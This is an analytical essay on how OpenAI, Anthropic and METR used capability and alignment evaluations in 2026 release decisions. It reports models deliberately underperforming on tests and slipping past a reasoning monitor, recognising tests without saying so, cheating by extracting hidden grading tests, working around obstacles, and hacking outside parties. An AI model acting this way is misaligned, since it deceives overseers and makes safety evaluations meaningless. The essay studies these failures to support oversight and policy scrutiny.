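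None of these precautionary ratings stopped a release, but they changed who got access, how closely OpenAI monitored the model and, for Astra, when it came out. The policy is meant to make a dangerous model safe enough to release, so a release does not show that the policy failed. A sceptic could still say that the releases were always likely, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Deciding between these views would take a case in which OpenAI refused to release a model because its safeguards weren't good enough.

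### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to such a case. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped a planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave the model as an example of "holding back" when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests more a delay than a cancellation.

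These tests measured how the model behaves rather than what it can do, so they were what Shevlane and colleagues (2023) call alignment evaluations. On the public record, then, alignment results kept a finished OpenAI model off the market, while capability results led to conditions on release.

Capability probably still mattered in the background. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against a misaligned model if it rates the model High or Critical in any area. A model that strays outside its instructions is a nuisance if it is weak and a serious threat if it can break into an operating system overnight. But OpenAI already knew from the original Astra roughly how capable the next version would be, so it did not need a new dangerous capability evaluation to see that the lapses were serious. This is a small point against reading "necessary" to mean that every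 model needs new tests, though the capability still had to be measured at some stage.

### Who has to prove what

Under OpenAI's default, a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is not dangerous, instead of waiting until somebody has shown that it is. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and the strongest supporters of the shift disagree about how far it should go.

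Luca Righetti argues that failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing one is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. OpenAI similarly writes that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI's precautionary default also addresses Righetti's worry about inaction, because a suggestive result is enough to bring in safeguards.

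In *Taking Control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a stricter rule, under which companies building powerful systems would have to present affirmative evidence that the risk of human extinction stays below an acceptable level. A model would be forbidden by default until its developer met that requirement.

If a new model failed every dangerous capability evaluation, Righetti would take that as a fairly good reason to release it, provided the tests were easy enough that any dangerous model would pass. Miotti and Wasil could accept the failures as part of the affirmative evidence, but they would ask why anyone should believe that a dangerous model would have passed. If Righetti can answer that question, the two sides may nearly agree about this model. They would still differ if the answer is poor. Miotti and Wasil would then not release the model, whereas OpenAI's default requires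 safeguards and then allows release.

They also differ in who judges the proof. At OpenAI, staff run the tests, an internal group reviews them and the company's leaders decide. A burden of proof is useful even when a company judges its own case, because somebody has to write the argument down, but it's much lighter than one that a regulator enforces.

OpenAI has since moved some way toward Miotti and Wasil's position. In September it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, later proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about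 to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

It would also still need a measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains are among the most important for safety tests to detect.

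### Ruling a danger out is a clearance

If OpenAI treated every doubt about a capability as danger, it would rate every model Critical in every category. It therefore stops applying the precautionary default when it decides that tests have ruled a capability out. That decision clears the model of the capability, so it needs as much support as any other clearance.

The Astra release included a warning about cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the model did not need a Critical rating in biology and did not reach High in self-improvement. The table below shows OpenAI's biology results, with Astra's score on each test in the last column. For the High tests, that column also gives a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. For Critical tests that OpenAI also ran on a version trained not to refuse, it gives the better of the two results.

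| Test | Rating at stake | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
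| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four High tests, and OpenAI gave it a precautionary High rating, adding that laboratory trials might change this. One of the three passes depends on counting refusals as successes, which OpenAI did because a user might find a way round them. Without this adjustment, Astra scored 63.3% on the test of hands-on knowledge, below the threshold. The adjustment is a good way to build caution into a score because it puts an upper bound on the error from refusals, though it can't correct for poor tools or weak prompts.

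The Critical tests have no such correction, and their thresholds are less settled. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was "difficult" for three of the four tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra would need to improve by about 14% to reach the threshold on the virus-shell test. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four tests a model would have to pass to count as Critical. All four concern biological design, which OpenAI believes is one of several bottlenecks between a model and the Critical level.

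For self-improvement, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which was still below the company's threshold for High. Such results need to be read with care. In March OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.4 partly because of low scores on OPQA, a test of twenty real research problems. The company has now retired OPQA because some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which lowered every model's score and made it easier to clear a model for release. The other tests may still have justified the decision, but OpenAI reported the fault only after GPT-5.4 was out.

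Deliberate underperformance is the most awkward problem for these clearances. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

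Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI did not report evidence that it deliberately underperforms on capability tests without being told to. Its low biology scores probably reflect its real ability. Still, OpenAI cleared Astra based on low scores while saying that it couldn't reliably detect deliberately lowered ones. The Preparedness Framework suggests using a conservative upper bound on the results of models that have both the ability and the tendency to underperform deliberately. Astra has the ability, and a model could also hide the tendency if it had one.

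OpenAI could rely less on tests by letting a new model inherit its predecessors' highest rating by default, unless strong evidence pointed the other way. This is roughly what has happened with High in cybersecurity since February. For first-time ratings, it could publish detection rates from positive controls, though a suitable reference model may not exist for Critical biology. Under the current policy, a model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below High ordinarily inherits that clearance and needs no extra safety measures.

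### The four questions

OpenAI's concessions are unusually specific, so critics can see which weaknesses to examine. It describes its scores as lower bounds, admits that training data may have inflated a headline result, and reports that its monitors would miss covert underperformance.

OpenAI relies on the default and on layered safeguards to cover the gaps. In cybersecurity, this would have worked even if the tests had understated Astra's abilities somewhat, because the model already had the highest rating. A mistaken clearance in self-improvement would also have mattered little, because a High rating there requires only the security controls that Astra's biology and cybersecurity ratings already required. Safeguards triggered by a rating in one area can therefore help cover a danger missed in another. A mistaken clearance in biology would be more serious, since OpenAI kept Astra's biological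 safeguards at the High level and was only beginning to prepare for Critical.

Lower scores would have left Astra at High in cybersecurity, with fewer controls during development. Higher scores in biology would have raised its rating there, though nobody outside the company can say exactly how much higher they would have had to be. OpenAI did not name a result that would have kept Astra from release altogether. It did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of a result that, as far as the public knows, concerned the model's behaviour.

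A year without incident after release can't settle whether a precautionary rating was needed, but laboratory trials could still show that the High rating in biology was unnecessary. Decisions to rule out a rating are at greater risk of being proved wrong, because a single expert using Astra to design a dangerous new pathogen would show that OpenAI was wrong to rule out Critical.

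## Anthropic's scaling policy and its 2026 risk reports

In May 2025, two months before OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High rating, Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 against a danger it could neither confirm nor rule out. Its policy at the time also committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and made the pause conditional on what its competitors do. It now explains its decisions mainly through published reports on how much risk its models pose, and those reports rely on a good deal besides test results.

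### Numbers that the tests could not support

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) described the original as a set of if-then commitments that required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and the original policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safety procedures.

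The first version also required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic's online version history (2026) includes an October 2024 review of its compliance with these rules. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. Anthropic thought all of this had posed minimal risk.

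Version 2.0, which took effect that month, dropped the numbers. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, and it could wait up to six months between full assessments. This was stricter in one respect, because low scores on a fixed list of tests were no longer enough to clear a model. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company met a three-month deadline than whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

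### Safeguards without proof of danger

ASL-3 mainly addresses people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had planned four layers of protection: access controls, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of what gets through, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without having shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

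Anthropic's explanation of this uncertainty is one of the clearest statements of the position by any developer. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it "can no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risks are high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it responded by adding the safeguards.

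The safeguards against misuse did not depend on settling the question, so they would have worked even if the tests had understated the danger. The same month, though, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 required. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May, no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That reasoning is plausible, but the change also shows how a company can keep a default in force while changing what it requires.

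Anthropic reports that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. The experience is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if the safeguards for a suspected danger were very expensive or did not exist.

### What version 3.0 says about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, argues in its introduction that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

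An appendix lists the circumstances in which Anthropic still makes commitments that depend on its competitors. There, "highly capable" means that a model could dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
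| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors have similar models and weak protections | None listed |

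People worry most about the case in the last row. The policy does not forbid a pause in that case, and in April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the list. The first two commitments apply only to highly capable models, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger a delay under either.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold mattered. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels were also beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It said it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have undermined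 the policy's intent.

Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that if the commitment had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have written it that way, and that the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy was "of course massive".

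Karnofsky is right that the old text let Anthropic revise its commitments, so it gave the public notice of the company's intentions rather than a guarantee. But the commenter is also right about what changed. Version 2.0 had described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", and employees and customers could reasonably plan around that.

*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong discussion, offers another explanation, which is that Anthropic weakened the policy partly because it no longer believed it could devise evaluations that would prove a leading model safe. Anthropic's own account supports part of this, since it says that its biology tests can't show that a model is safe. It is less obvious why this would lead to a weaker pause. If tests can't show that a model is safe, a developer following the position would be expected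 to rely more on its default. Anthropic did so for known weapons, where it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more dangerous capabilities, it argued that the default was too great a burden for one company to bear alone.

### What the Risk Reports argue

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, the company has to describe the evidence about its models' capabilities and behavior, the protections in place, and the remaining risk. It also has to say whether the benefits justify that risk. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

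A Risk Report resembles a safety case, except that Anthropic can concede in it that the risk is high and still defend going ahead, for instance because competitors' models pose the same danger. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. The policy makes Anthropic more candid by requiring it to say openly when a model poses a significant risk. It also allows Anthropic to acknowledge every limitation of its tests, fail to establish that a model is safe, and still release it.

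The reports cover some models that the public never sees. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the writer of a newsletter on AI, says the August report included an unreleased "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A policy that covered only released models would have missed the highest of these scores. But the report described the company as of 15 July, which thezvi thought was a long time ago by August.

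Outside reviewers can check some of this reasoning. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval.

### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. ASL-3 addresses this danger, which Anthropic treats as present. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and the company has judged that its 2026 models do not cross it.

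harshitrathod (2026) reports that in April Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons for Mythos Preview "low with substantial uncertainty", the same as in its previous Risk Report. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold.

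Anthropic had changed the definition two weeks earlier. In February, CB-2 covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the version of 26 May, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains, a model has to be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world in which the best available AI dates from 2023.

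The sentence about Mythos 5 sounds much closer to the February wording than to the May one. Mythos 5 still might not have met the February threshold, which also required a weapon far beyond COVID-19, whereas the May version requires only harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The revision therefore made the threshold easier to reach on severity and apparently harder to reach on expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5 was cleared by its test results or by the new definition. Anthropic could settle this by judging each model against both versions for a while.

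The judgment is also hard to test. No earlier model is known to have this ability, so evaluators have no positive control, and an experiment with expert teams would take longer than the interval between models. On paper, a wrong answer matters less than it might seem, because if a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding and would probably require security against all but the strongest state attackers.

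### A threshold that moved until Anthropic met it

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the older version of the threshold, which required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as though the threshold might have been crossed. This was a sensible use of a conservative default and required little of the company.

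Version 3.0 then set the threshold at compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, its composite index of capabilities was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. harshitrathod reports that the company attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up research. It therefore concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model". Because the measured range includes a doubling, Anthropic could not have ruled out crossing the threshold without its judgment about the cause.

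Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July version, a doubling in the pace of progress, whether observed or expected by Anthropic, counts only if AI plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

That last provision mattered on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's direction.

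The November decision is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrites thresholds only to avoid crossing them. With it, Anthropic also issued a warning before any test on a current model required one. But the decision probably did not oblige the company to pause, because the firmest commitment in the policy applies when no competitor will soon have a similar model. According to Mathur, Amodei describes leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

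### The alignment risk update on Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a separate argument about whether Mythos Preview might cause harm of its own accord. This is mainly a question about the model's behaviour, but capability tests help answer it. Under version 3.0, a developer's case about the danger of AI sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer is supposed to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

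Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, follows this pattern. It describes the ways a model might cause harm, then presents evidence, starting with what Anthropic calls background expectations: how people use the model, the company's experience with earlier models, and where misalignment might come from. It then covers evidence from monitoring the training process, followed by assessments of relevant abilities, including whether the model can keep secrets, act carefully and decisively, and reason without revealing its thinking in its written reasoning. A model that did badly at these would have trouble carrying out a harmful plan unnoticed.

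In its summary, Anthropic concedes that Mythos Preview sometimes takes "concerning actions to work around obstacles", and that it is more capable and works more independently than earlier models. Anthropic says its monitoring and alignment tests have improved, but that it also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It does not think these errors pose significant risks at this level of capability, but it calls the standard of rigour insufficient for stronger models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the conclusion that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

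One of the errors damaged the evidence directly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains that a technical fault exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought, its written reasoning, to the reward function, which scores the model's output during training. A model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Redwood Research said the fault significantly reduced its confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave, though it was grateful that Anthropic had reported it.

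### How much a clean report should count

In a critique dated 31 July 2026, Alexa Pan argued that the conclusion rests largely on assuming a low probability of misalignment before any testing, and that the tests' detection rate is poorly established.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose that 5% of models like this one are misaligned and that the tests wrongly flag 5% of the aligned ones. If the tests catch 80% of the misaligned models, then out of 1,000 models, 10 misaligned and about 903 aligned ones get a clean report, so a model with a clean report has a 1.1% chance of being misaligned. If the tests catch only 30%, 35 misaligned models get a clean report and the chance rises to 3.7%. The table repeats the calculation with other invented priors.

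| Probability that the model is bad, before testing | After a clean report, if tests catch 30% | After a clean report, if tests catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 5.0% |

Someone who starts with a 1% estimate that a model is bad and uses the weak tests ends up more confident that it is safe than someone who starts at 5% and uses the strong ones. A developer can therefore report a very low risk after a clean set of tests even if the tests contributed almost nothing to that estimate. Lowering the estimate from 5% to 0.1% by testing alone would require tests that catch about 98% of bad models.

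A low prior can be reasonable, since Anthropic has watched earlier Claude models in use. But that experience becomes less relevant as models become more capable, and the update says that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than its predecessors. Some of the experience also came from similar tests on earlier models, so it may share the tests' blind spots.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate of alignment tests by using model organisms, models deliberately trained to misbehave, as positive controls. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi takes Anthropic's experiment of this kind to confirm that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations if it settled on fairly simple strategies during training. Yet thezvi is confident that Mythos Preview is about as well aligned as Anthropic thinks. These views are compatible if most of the confidence comes from the prior, which is roughly Pan's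 point. Something similar may explain why METR, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the methodology of an Anthropic Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes the detection rate harder to estimate. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but its written reasoning did not include this. Anthropic found the suspicion with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity.

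A model that suspects a test may not act differently, and this figure does not measure how often suspicion changed a model's behavior. It can't be compared with the 43% for Mythos 5.2, which counted transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice. But if a misaligned model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests catch fewer bad models than an experiment with unsuspecting ones would indicate. To continue with invented numbers, suppose that half of bad models recognize the tests, and that the tests catch none of these and 80% of the rest. The tests then catch 40% of bad models overall, and a clean report lowers a 5% prior to 3.2% instead of 1.1%.

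Deliberate underperformance on capability tests would also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges such problems in its policy, saying it cannot guarantee protection from a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also wants its external reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead. Neither measure shows how often testing would detect such problems, and more transcripts of the same kind won't show this either.

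### A default that its owner can rewrite

If evaluations are necessary but not sufficient, something else must protect people when the tests are wrong. A conservative default can do this, but it matters most when it is hard to follow, since a company needs no rule to take easy precautions. Anthropic kept the default for known weapons, where it could manage the burden. It withdrew its unconditional commitment to pause before it had to apply that commitment to a model that needed safeguards it couldn't build.

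Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise nobody could keep would not have protected anyone, and that it announced the change before reaching the higher levels. One company's pause might also achieve little if others carried on. But that argument is about the world's total risk and gives a developer no reason to think its own model is safe, so it could justify releasing a dangerous model as easily as a safe one.

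In November 2026, after the rewrite, Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks substantial in such a close race. The delay is evidence that a company can stop without a rule requiring it to, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay of a year, or one whose length it had not chosen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

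Since February, Anthropic's safety measures have depended much more on its willingness to take them than on requirements. For known weapons, it still has a default that works whatever the test results. For novel weapons and automated research, it relies on published arguments, outside reviewers and its leaders' judgment. These may be good, but they would probably fail if the evidence they depend on were wrong. A law could restore the missing requirements, as Amodei's proposals for legislation imply.

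### The four questions

Anthropic concedes that its quick biology tests can't support a strong argument in either direction, that its threshold for automated research was hard to define, and that its processes contained errors that would be unacceptable for stronger models.

To compensate for weaknesses in the tests, Anthropic relies on ASL-3 safeguards, monitoring, and expectations based on earlier models. The ASL-3 safeguards would help against misuse even if the biology tests had missed a capability. The expectations could also remain useful if a test were faulty, but they are least reliable for a model unlike its predecessors. Monitoring is only partly independent of the tests, because a model that could hide its intentions during testing might also hide them from monitoring.

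It is difficult to say which result would have changed the decisions. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The CB-2 definition describes an ability without naming a score, and Anthropic did not publish a detection rate below which it would have withheld its verdict in the alignment update.

The most relevant later events happened during testing rather than after release. thezvi recounts Nathan Calvin's objection to a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude had hacked outside parties. In the letter, which it later walked back, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The incidents don't refute a claim that severe harm is very unlikely, but they give outsiders a reason to ask what Anthropic would accept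 as evidence of misaligned goals. The company could answer by describing such evidence before it next publishes a verdict.

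## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly assess the danger of their own models. In June, METR (2026) published an outside assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. METR had tested Sol before its release. METR's best-known test produced three estimates of Sol's ability, the highest more than twenty times the lowest, and METR trusted none of them. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

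### What a time horizon measures

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. That length is measured in human working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

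METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

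p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in an earlier version of the test. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

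The tasks are also tidier than real work because a computer must be able to score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says the sample of human testers was small and biased. These faults matter less when the results are used to clear a model than when they are used to warn about one because, as Righetti argued, failing an easy test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one.

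### Three ways to count cheating

Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software.

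METR normally scores such attempts as failures. Suppose a model tries a twelve-hour task six times, solves it honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the four attempts, and 83% if cheating counts as success. Over the whole set of tasks, the three treatments gave these results for Sol:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
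|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done as well in these attempts as in its honest ones |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Sol could have solved the task honestly |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

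The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, may be too high or too low. Cheating that the reviewers missed would count as honest success and make the estimate too high. Sol may also have cheated on tasks that it could have solved honestly, which would make the estimate too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but a reader can't tell from this figure whether Sol was weaker than Mythos.

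This is partly a problem of elicitation. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also influence how often a model cheats. Stricter instructions might therefore have produced more honest attempts, or they might only have taught the model which behavior to hide.

### A test with too few hard tasks

Even without the cheating, METR would have struggled to measure Sol. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need both easier and harder tasks, but strong models solve nearly everything in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

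The suite contains 228 tasks. The version METR (2026) released in January doubled the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. METR had measured human times for just five of these and estimated the rest, so errors in a few estimates can change the result for a strong model. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

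Beyond the length of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve falls to 50% at 64 hours if its slope, β, is 1, and at 256 hours if β is 0.5. With few long tasks, evaluators can't determine which slope is right. The 270-hour estimate for Sol, nearly seven working weeks, is an extrapolation of this kind.

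Other evaluators have also run out of hard tasks. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test therefore gave evidence of a limit on Sol's abilities but not on those of a model released a few months later. UK AISI said its results showed only the newer models' minimum abilities.

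### How METR reached its verdict

METR relied on two other kinds of evidence, Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it inferred that Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art". It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

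The argument also requires that the best models of the time were well short of automating research, a premise METR leaves out of its summary. The premise seems reasonable. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and horizons doubled every 196 days (the long-run rate) or every 89 days (the rate since 2024), a leading model in late June would have had a horizon of roughly 20 to 35 hours. METR published no such calculation, and the starting figure is very uncertain. But research projects can take months, so the starting figure would have to be far too low to overturn the conclusion.

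METR also assumed that no large jump had occurred and that OpenAI's scores were a fair guide. Cheating on those benchmarks would have made Sol look more capable than it was, which is the safer error when clearing a model, but deliberate underperformance would have made it look less capable. METR didn't report finding deliberate underperformance, though it saw Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation.

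METR had access to Sol's written reasoning and to a version of the model without its usual restrictions, but its independence was limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. These limits matter more because the headline test failed and some of the evidence that replaced it came from OpenAI.

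### What would have changed METR's mind

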